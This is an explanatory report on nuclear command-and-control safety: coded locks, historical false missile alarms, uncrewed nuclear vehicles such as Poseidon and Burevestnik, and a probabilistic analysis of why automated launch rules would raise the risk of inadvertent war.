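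The coded locks, called permissive action links, were developed out of concern that nuclear weapons could be captured. In 1960 members of Congress visiting American allies in Europe saw allied aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The military resisted for some time because a crew that never received the code would be unable to use its weapon. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. If so, the missiles' locks gave almost no protection for years, but the Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code.

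The two-person rule requires two people to be present, each knowing the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. This rule is the main protection against insiders, who already have a pass, know the routine and may have years to choose their moment. Screening also helps, but it is imperfect. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that members of the unit guarding missiles at F.E. Warren had used LSD off duty, and the Air Force disciplined 14 airmen.

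Tamper seals are the weakest item in the table if people expect them to keep intruders out. A seal only shows a later inspector that somebody has been in, provided the inspector looks carefully and knows what an intact seal should look like. Roger Johnston and his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 kinds of seal and found that simple methods could quickly defeat all of them. They recommended better training for inspectors as well as better seals.

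Only the first two safeguards in the table work without people nearby. A vehicle that patrols for months without a crew can carry a coded lock, but it has no second person to object and no inspector to check the seals.

### When the lines go dead

On 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have wanted to cut these links. According to the blog Disaster-Wise (2014), SAC told bomber crews to prepare for takeoff while it used short-wave radio to establish that no attack had taken place. The cause was a failure at a microwave relay station on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs.

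Disaster-Wise blames a telephone technician's error, while Alan Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* (1998), blames an overheated motor at the station. Both accounts are second-hand, so the cause remains uncertain, but they agree that one relay failure cut the links. Phillips adds that SAC believed it had several independent lines, when all of them ran through that station.

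The officers had little time for inquiries. The Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a plan for radars that would alert SAC at least 15 minutes before missiles from Soviet territory struck. In a real attack, a few minutes on the radio would have used up a good part of that warning. Officers sometimes acted before they found the innocent explanation. The space physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News that during a solar storm in 1967, SAC was placing additional aircraft on "ready to launch" status while Air Force space weather officers were still trying to convince their superiors that the sun was the cause.

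The Bomb Alarm System, a United States network, was meant to settle this kind of doubt. It used optical sensors near 99 American cities and bases to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. On the display, green meant normal, yellow meant a fault and red meant an explosion. The separate colour for faults was sensible, because an officer would otherwise have had to guess why a sensor had stopped reporting.

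On 9 November 1965, a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. The affected sensors should have shown yellow, but according to Phillips, circuit errors made the displays for two cities show red. A nuclear attack would also have cut the power, so the blackout appeared to confirm the red lights. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

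The blackout had probably caused the false red lights by exposing a flaw in circuits that worked well enough with normal power, so the two events were not separate pieces of evidence. An officer can ask whether one event explains the other, but both conditions of an automatic rule that requires "no power and a red light" would have been met.

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a more alarming case, in which a precaution against false warnings could have caused one. SAC kept a B-52 in the air near Thule to watch the radar, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If they had, the radar, the aircraft and the communication lines might all have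 gone silent while the bomb alarm showed red, as if the base had been attacked.

In May 2024, during a conventional war, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, its official deterrence policy, updated later that year, lists conditions in which it could use them, including an enemy action against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). The policy leaves that judgement to people, who could see at Armavir that the attackers had used drones. An automated system that recorded only the loss of the radar would have had much less information to act on.

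### What should a machine do with silence?

Silence is poor evidence of an attack because faults can cause it much more often than attacks do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faults cut off a command post once every ten years and a nuclear attack does so once every 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, faults would cause 100 silences and an attack would cause one, so a machine that treated every silence as an attack would be wrong 100 times out of 101.

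A second condition helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the machine also waits for a flash sensor to show red, and the sensor does so falsely during one innocent silence in 100. There would then be one false case for each real one. But a fault that cuts the line can also upset the sensor, as the 1965 blackout apparently did in two cities. If that happened one time in ten, there would be ten false cases for each real one. Perimeter combined lost contact with signs of an explosion, so its safety depended heavily on how independent those signals were.

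Designers can instead make a system stand down when it loses contact. During the Cold War, SAC's bombers could take off on warning and fly to a set point, where they turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. This protects well against a false alarm, but an enemy who jams the radio can stop the retaliation. No rule for silence satisfies both halves of the always/never requirement. A state that fears for its second-strike capability will be tempted to treat silence as permission to launch.

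A better system would treat silence only as a reason to investigate. It could try other routes, report which links had failed and warn a person, without passing on any authority to launch. It would still depend on its designers knowing which routes were truly separate. In 1961 the Strategic Air Command wrongly believed that it knew this, and it needed short-wave radio, outside the failed network, to find out what had happened.

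### Poseidon and Burevestnik

If these problems occur on an uncrewed nuclear vehicle, no repair crew can reach it to fix them. Russia is developing two such vehicles, the underwater Poseidon and the cruise missile Burevestnik. Each is meant to carry a nuclear warhead and run on a small nuclear reactor, which would give it a very long range. According to the analyst Pavel Podvig in The Moscow Times (2025), Russia wants its president to be able to say that American missile defences do not affect these systems.

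Poseidon is about 20 metres long and two metres across. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) reports Putin's claim that on 28 October 2025 Russia launched one from a submarine and, for the first time, also started its nuclear power unit. His statement leaves open whether the vehicle could find its way across an ocean, wait there or obey an order to stop.

The submarine *Khabarovsk*, built to carry Poseidon, first went to sea in August 2026 and must still pass its trials before the Russian navy accepts it. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) notes that nothing confirms Poseidon exists as a finished weapon, and that Russia can't test the complete system without risking an environmental disaster. Putin, however, said in May 2026 that work on both weapons was in its final stage, according to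 TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. Russian military experts expect the first Poseidons to begin patrols before 2030.

Burevestnik has a longer public record, including many failures. Russia had tested it at least 13 times by 2019, with only two partial successes, according to American intelligence and Western analysts cited in *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET. Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, an average of some 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Norway confirmed the launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*. The distance and flight time remain Russian claims, and the defence ministry released no film.

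Two Russian aircraft that track missile tests arrived at Novaya Zemlya in August 2026. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) quotes a Norwegian analyst who thought their arrival might mean another test. No confirmed launch appears to have followed.

Very little is publicly known about how autonomous either weapon is. Both steer without a crew, but so does any cruise missile. Gerasimov said that Burevestnik manoeuvred vertically and horizontally in the 2025 test, but it could have been following a pre-programmed route. For Poseidon, Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian article suggesting that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, and the naval analyst H.I. Sutton, who expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes because simple systems are more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that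 Poseidon could select its own target, and nothing made public since shows that it can.

A more worrying possibility is a weapon that needs very little intelligence and lies still in the ocean until it receives a signal to start its mission. The Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon could do this, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He was giving his view of what the weapon could do, not describing an announced plan. If he is right, Russia could leave a nuclear warhead unattended at sea for months.

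### Lost, captured and recovered

Conventional drones show what can happen to a vehicle with nobody on board. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that had come down largely intact on Iranian territory. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials said it had malfunctioned. The public evidence does not settle which account is true, but either way an adversary obtained secret technology. Iran later built drones that resembled the RQ-170.

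The RQ-170 belonged to one of the most capable air forces in the world. Uncrewed aircraft usually have instructions for a lost link, such as flying home, but these help only if the aircraft can still fly and determine its position. A similar loss with a nuclear weapon on board would have started a search for the warhead and a confrontation over who could keep it. A coded lock would probably have prevented Iran from using the weapon, but not from studying its design or removing the nuclear material.

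Capturing a vehicle may not require a fault. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The drone was a slow glider that measured water temperature and salinity. Its mother ship, the USNS *Bowditch*, was nearby and about to recover it. The American crew radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese vessel sailed away with it. China said it had taken an unidentified object out of the water to protect shipping, and returned the drone five days later.

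Both governments could treat the seizure as a minor dispute because the drone was unarmed and its mission unclassified. The Chinese sailors also ran little risk, since there was no crew to fight or detain. The glider is an imperfect parallel for a waiting Poseidon, which would be much harder to find and far more dangerous to handle. Still, a navy that discovered a Poseidon near its coast would have a strong reason to tow it away or destroy it, and Russia might learn only that it had lost contact with the weapon.

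Recovering one's own vehicle can also kill people. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russian officials never named the weapon, but Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* recounts that the United States said it was Burevestnik. An American diplomat told the United Nations that October that the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test the year before. This official account is specific, but it comes from a rival government that did not publish its evidence.

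The accident is also relevant to recall. An operator can recall a drone aircraft, land it and use it again, but a nuclear-powered missile that turned back would have to come down somewhere with a hot reactor, and possibly a warhead, on board. No public evidence shows that Burevestnik can land safely. A leader might therefore hesitate to recall it even if it were technically possible.

### The argument against uncrewed patrols

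Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes. Armed forces expect to get only the platforms back, and these have always had crews. Horowitz and colleagues argue that removing the crew would in effect leave the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and the onboard software, since nobody on the vehicle could physically prevent the weapon's use.

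Horowitz and colleagues see a dilemma in the vehicle's communications link. If the vehicle can receive orders, an intruder might block them or send false ones. If engineers cut the link to keep intruders out, nobody can call the vehicle back, and somebody could still tamper with it in port or through its maintenance equipment. A crew on board could at least disconnect a system that was behaving strangely. In the worst case, which the researchers consider less likely, a third party could take over one country's vehicle and use it to attack another country.

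A state might want uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft because they can stay in the air longer than crewed ones. Crews tire, and the longest B-2 bomber missions have lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2019. A government that could keep armed aircraft in the air for days would worry less about losing them on the ground, which might calm a crisis. Cheaper drones might also attract a poorer nuclear state, though they would be easier to shoot down.

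Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon would only slightly increase Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate, because it could reach ports and fleets but not missile silos or command centres far inland. American officers have shown little interest in uncrewed nuclear platforms. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber that he liked having a "man in the loop". A Russian general, by contrast, said in 2012 that his country might have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

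### Is a ballistic missile any different?

Defenders of uncrewed vehicles can reply that ballistic missiles also have nobody on board, guide themselves and cannot be stopped after launch, and that the nuclear powers have lived with them for more than 60 years. By this argument, anyone who objects to leaving a machine alone with a warhead should object to missiles too.

The reply is right that once a leader has ordered a strike, it makes little moral or practical difference whether a rocket or a torpedo carries the warhead. But a vehicle on patrol is unattended while it waits, before anyone has decided to use it. A missile waits for years in a silo or a submarine with people in charge of it, and is unattended only during its flight of about 30 minutes.

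The longer a vehicle operates, the more likely it is to encounter a fault, a storm or an enemy. If serious faults occur at random, on average once every *T* hours, the chance of at least one during *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). The table uses an invented *T* of 10,000 hours for every vehicle. Real rates would differ and are secret. The Poseidon journey assumes a speed of 70 knots, as Horowitz and colleagues do.

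| Vehicle | Time alone | Has a leader ordered the strike? | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 30 minutes | Yes | 1 in 20,000 |
| Burevestnik, on a flight as long as the 2025 test | 15 hours | Presumably | About 1 in 670 |
| Poseidon, sent straight from the Barents Sea to New York | 57 hours | Yes | About 1 in 180 |
| Poseidon, waiting at sea for 90 days | 2,160 hours | No | About 1 in 5 |

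The two Poseidon rows describe the same weapon. If Russia keeps it inside a crewed submarine until an order arrives, it resembles a very slow missile and the defenders' reply mostly succeeds, but the reply fails if Russia leaves it on the seabed. Experts cited by 凤凰网 expect Russia to keep at least one carrier submarine at sea at all times, which suggests the weapon would stay aboard, while Boltenkov's remark suggests it would be left on the seabed.

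Poseidon's slowness raises a problem that a fast missile does not. During its 57-hour journey, the war could end or leaders could agree to end it. If Russia could not recall Poseidon, its negotiators would be offering peace with a nuclear strike still on the way. Launching from near Bermuda would cut the journey to about ten and a half hours, which is still long enough for a government to change its mind.

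A recall order would help only if it reached the vehicle, and radio works badly under water. Engineers would also have to decide how easily the vehicle should accept an order to stop. A vehicle that obeys any plausible stop signal is safer in peacetime, but an enemy could forge the signal and disarm it. If the vehicle requires strict proof, it might reject a genuine order that was damaged in transmission.

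Being able to recall a weapon could also tempt a leader to launch it earlier. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν για να τρομοκρατήσει* (2026) relays remarks from the Telegraph by William Alberque, a former NATO official. He imagines Russia releasing Poseidons at the start of a crisis and warning the United States that they would strike its submarine bases if it intervened. No leader could use a ballistic missile that way, because it would arrive before talks began. The threat would work best if Washington believed that the Poseidons would attack unless Moscow called them off, but a broken radio would also do the most harm under that arrangement, because Moscow could not stop the attack.

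A nuclear weapon in orbit would be alone for even longer. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Putting a warhead in space would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and nobody has shown that Russia has done so. Kristensen and colleagues report that in April 2025 a Russian satellite that analysts link to the project appeared to be spinning out of control in orbit, where no crew could reach it.

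## How often do warning systems raise false alarms, and what would automation change?

American officers evaluated about 1,000 possible missile threats to North America between 1977 and 1983, none of which was an attack. Six alarms reached a second level of review, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the third, which brings in the president. In the worst cases, people rejected the warning within minutes, mainly because other sensors showed nothing. An automatic response would have been safe in those cases only if its designers had built in the same check against other sensors and protected that check from the fault that caused the alarm.

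### What the declassified counts show

An odd reading in the American system could lead to three kinds of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to decide whether a reading might be a threat. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president. The best public figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators who investigated the system (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

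| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven conferences a day. Most of the routine conferences dealt with real events the sensors had detected, and the rest with changes to the sensors themselves. The satellites compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.

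*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives a longer series. From 1977 to 1983 there were 43 to 255 display conferences a year, with an average of 143, and each year had either two threat assessments or none. The series includes the 78 from 1979, so it apparently leaves out the routine conferences. NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so nobody outside the system knows today's rate.

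The four threat assessments of 1979 and 1980 had four different causes:

- **3 October 1979:** a radar tracked a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and impact.
- **9 November 1979:** simulated attack data appeared on the live warning display.
- **15 March 1980:** Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one produced an unusual "threat fan", the area in which a missile might land.
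- **3 June 1980:** a faulty chip put false numbers into messages.

The October incident was the only one in which a sensor mistook a harmless object for a missile. The missiles detected in March were real, and in November and June the sensors worked correctly but the error arose in the computers and communications equipment behind them. NORAD officials told the senators that such equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

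### November 1979: the test that looked real

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

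Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed anomalies because they received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, the alarm had triggered other responses. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

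Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, while Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. In the headline of a later posting, the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400 and reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes afterwards that an "attack was underway". That timing is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's account, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

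The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "inexplicably" moved to the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. Engineers could not replicate the failure, and NORAD's commander could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but did not get the money.

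Brown assured Carter that it could not happen again, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the rule covered only one connection between test data and live data, and another caused a false alarm on 5 March 1980. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*, a simulated target registered as a real one during a radar test that day, and NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute after the simulation began. The radar was not yet in service, and the staff had followed their procedures exactly.

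### June 1980: the wrong numbers

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his standing instructions were to alert them on any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

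Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. It stayed in the air for several hours.

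This was probably also the night Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, nearly woke the president. Robert Gates recounts in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, phoned him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm that night began shortly before three, Odom is on record as having listened to the conference call, and 2,200 is the kind of number the fault produced.

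NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled them randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own display was correct, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. The diagnosis is not quite certain, since Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

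Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data and only people could order a response. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because the data did not justify starting the bombers' engines, but starting them was still a long way from an attack. The senators were also concerned that the staff had seemed confused even after they knew the data were wrong. If a real attack had followed the false alarm, the staff might have spent its first minutes looking for a computer fault.

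### September 1983: the satellite alarm

The Soviet case is less well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American Minuteman missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars detected nothing. By Petrov's account, more than 20 minutes passed before he could be sure.

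The usual explanation is that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up in an unusual way. The satellites watched those fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket plume would stand out against dark space. This was meant to reduce the problem of reflections but did not eliminate it.

Most of what the public knows comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later and from the memoirs of a retired Soviet general, so minute-by-minute accounts deserve some caution. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Barrett and colleagues treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that did not escalate.

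### What is the chance that an alarm is real?

An attack is so rare that even a very good sensor will produce more false alarms than real ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much:

P(attack | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, *d* is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.00001 (one attack in about 270 years), *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001. The table applies these figures to ten million days, 100 of which would have an attack.

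| Condition for an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% | 2.7 years |
| Two independent sensors both report one | 98 | 10 | About 91% | 2,700 years |
| Both report one, but the second errs in 10% of the cases in which the first does | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% | 27 years |

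The last column matters most for automation because it gives the average time until a machine that launched whenever its condition was met would start a war by mistake. A modest link between the two sensors' errors cuts that time from 2,700 years to 27, even though the sensors in the second and third rows perform equally well when tested one at a time.

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. The figure for *f* is less arbitrary because it comes from six threat assessment conferences in seven years, or about 0.002 a day. Officers had already screened out most false readings before those conferences met, so a machine working without them could let more through.

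In a crisis *p* rises. If *p* were 100 times as high, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about half the time, so officers are right to take a warning more seriously when war seems possible. But the old American procedure went further than the formula justifies. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and "strategic intelligence", meaning evidence that a rival might be preparing to attack. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a tense week the intelligence would already be positive, so one false sensor reading could produce high confidence in an attack. The unexplained loss of a sensor could also count as a sign of attack.

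Treating intelligence as a second sensor assumes that its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In a crisis they may not be, because both sides hold exercises, move forces and fire test missiles, and the same activity can worry intelligence analysts and produce odd radar readings.

### Why sensors go wrong together

Two unrelated errors seldom coincide. Barrett and colleagues estimate that a missile display conference usually takes about 3.5 minutes to resolve. At 143 conferences a year, one would be in progress about 0.1 per cent of the time. Errors with a common cause are much more dangerous, and there are several documented ways they arise.

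Shared equipment can make it harder to check a false alarm independently. In 1980, the satellites and the radar designed to detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. Strategic Air Command could therefore check a reported submarine attack against raw data, but for much of the evidence on land-based missiles it depended on the NORAD computers that had produced the false alarm.

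A real event with an innocent explanation can also cause a false alarm. When the Soviet Union fired four training missiles in March 1980, each gave off real heat and followed a real path. Satellites and radars can agree completely about such a launch, but their agreement doesn't show where the missile is going or why someone fired it. Agreement is just as uninformative if an opponent has deceived both sensors.

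Physically independent sensors can also raise the same false alarm if they share a design flaw. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. A second radar of the same design could have produced the same false alarm, but an infrared satellite would not have.

### Estimating the risk of an inadvertent war

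Barrett and colleagues built a model to turn false alarms into a yearly risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. By this they mean that one country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The model treats alarms as random events with a steady average rate. In simplified form:

rate of inadvertent war = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

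The model adds this up for ordinary false alarms and for nuclear terrorist attacks that resemble a missile strike, in both calm periods and crises. For crises, it also includes minor alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. If alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*).

The result depends heavily on *w*, the time available for a decision. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives a most likely value of about 20 minutes for an American decision on an attack by land-based missiles, if evidence from one kind of sensor is enough. With *y* at 3.5 minutes, only 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be open after that time. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the time falls to about three and a quarter minutes, and about 40 per cent of alarms would still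 be open. For Russia, the most likely time in the submarine case is effectively zero.

The model produces these yearly probabilities:

| | If leaders might launch even in calm periods | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

A median of 0.9 per cent corresponds to about one war in 110 years. But that column ranges from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14, so the median means little on its own.

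Much of the uncertainty is about what leaders would do, for which there is almost no evidence. For a crisis, the model treats every probability of launching, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, it uses a single case from 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch, which gives an average of one third. If leaders would be far more cautious than these averages imply, the estimates are too high.

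Other inputs are also weak. The alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's system behaves much like the American one. Their most likely frequency of crises, one in 50 years, counts only the Cuban missile crisis. They thought this might be too high for the calmer relations after the Cold War, but they published before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. They also warn that the model omits many ways the systems could fail.

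The historical record is too short to show whether the risk of inadvertent nuclear war is low. By one calculation, 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 8 per cent a year.

The model is more useful for comparing changes than for predicting a date. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because officers would have longer to resolve an alarm. The model can also be applied to automation, though its creators did not use it for that. An automatic launch rule would set the last term, the chance that the leader launches, to one. With the model's averages, this would double the risk from serious alarms in a crisis and triple it in calm periods. The less likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm, the more automation would increase the risk. If the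 true chance is one in 100, automation would make the risk 100 times as large.

### What an automatic response would have done

How automation would have changed each historical alarm depends on the rule the machine followed. The table compares three simple rules. Its entries are inferences from the known facts, because neither country is known to have connected such a system to its warning centres.

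| Alarm | Launch when the warning centre reports an attack | Launch when satellites and radars separately report one | Launch only after nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| March 1980, Soviet training missiles | Depends on how the software read the threat fan | Depends on how the software read the threat fan | No launch |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Launch | No launch | No launch |
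| September 1983, satellite alarm | Launch | No launch | No launch |

The first rule would have failed in three of the four cases. Requiring a minimum number of missiles would have helped only a little. A threshold of 100 would have blocked the 1983 false alarm, which showed five missiles, but not the false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 or the false alarm of June 1980, when the count jumped from 2 to 200.

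The second rule does much better, but it needs raw data from sensors that share no computer. It also has to wait for the radars, and a government worried about short warning times will be reluctant to do that. The third rule would have ignored all four alarms, which is the main argument for systems like Perimeter, although a single accidental explosion poses a problem for such a rule.

Parts of the response were already close to automatic. In June 1980, a rule required the SAC controller to send crews to their bombers, even though NORAD had just told him it saw no sign of an attack. The crew of the aircraft that took off over the Pacific after the all-clear was also following procedure. These steps did no harm because they could be reversed, but a nuclear launch cannot be.

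Automation could also have ended both American alarms sooner. In November 1979, officers took about a minute to notice that the display disagreed with the sensors, and software with access to both could have done it in a second. Several of the repairs made after June 1980 automated checks like this. NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and an alarm that sounded whenever its equipment sent a real warning. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message that lets the receiver detect changes made in transit. The routine test message no longer had a space for the number of missiles. SAC also began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

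All of these automate checking and leave the response to people. A mistake in them might delay a genuine warning, which is serious, but it would not launch anything. In a 1980 memo reported by Time, Brown told Carter that the "automated parts" of the system might mislead from time to time but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action as a result. The second claim relied on the same division, with people between the computers and the weapons.

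### Is a record from 1980 still a guide?

Most of the equipment that produced these alarms is no longer in use. NORAD opened a separate test facility in September 1980, and according to GAO, fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities cost more than $16 million. Today's satellites are far better, and Northrop's classifier removed 80 per cent of false tracks in its trial. NORAD's earlier rate of one threat assessment every 14 months is therefore not a reliable guide to the current rate.

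However, an automatic system can tolerate very few false alarms. In the illustrative example, cutting one sensor's false alarms by 80 per cent raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. To reach 91 per cent with a single sensor, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million days. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence by observing the system would take about 8,200 years of operation, even if no false alarms occurred.

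Much of the equipment was also new when it failed, which makes the age of the record less of a problem. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD's computer system, conceived in 1968, came on line in 1979, the year of the first big alarm. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes it as still short of its initial operating capability in 1981, and attributes this to poor management and unsuitable computers. The radar that reported a simulation as a target in March 1980 had not yet entered service. The Soviet satellite system had been on duty for about a year when it reported five missiles. The United States is now replacing much of its warning and command equipment, so the years around 1980 may be a better guide to what comes next than a quiet decade with long-established equipment would be.

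The lack of recent public alarms is not strong evidence that they have stopped, because NORAD does not publish the figures. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later RAND paper by Barrett, still lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events a government could mistake for an attack. More countries also launch rockets now than in 1980, so there are more real launches to interpret.

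The old rates are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, and this is the main reason not to treat Barrett and colleagues' percentages as current. The kinds of failure are more likely to persist than the rates. They include test data in a live system, a corrupted message, an innocent launch and an unexpected reflection. Newer software may make some of them harder to spot. The false attack of June 1980 was easy to recognise because the numbers were random and each command post saw something different. If software had first merged the data into one picture, the error might have looked more like that of November 1979, when every screen showed a complete and coherent attack.

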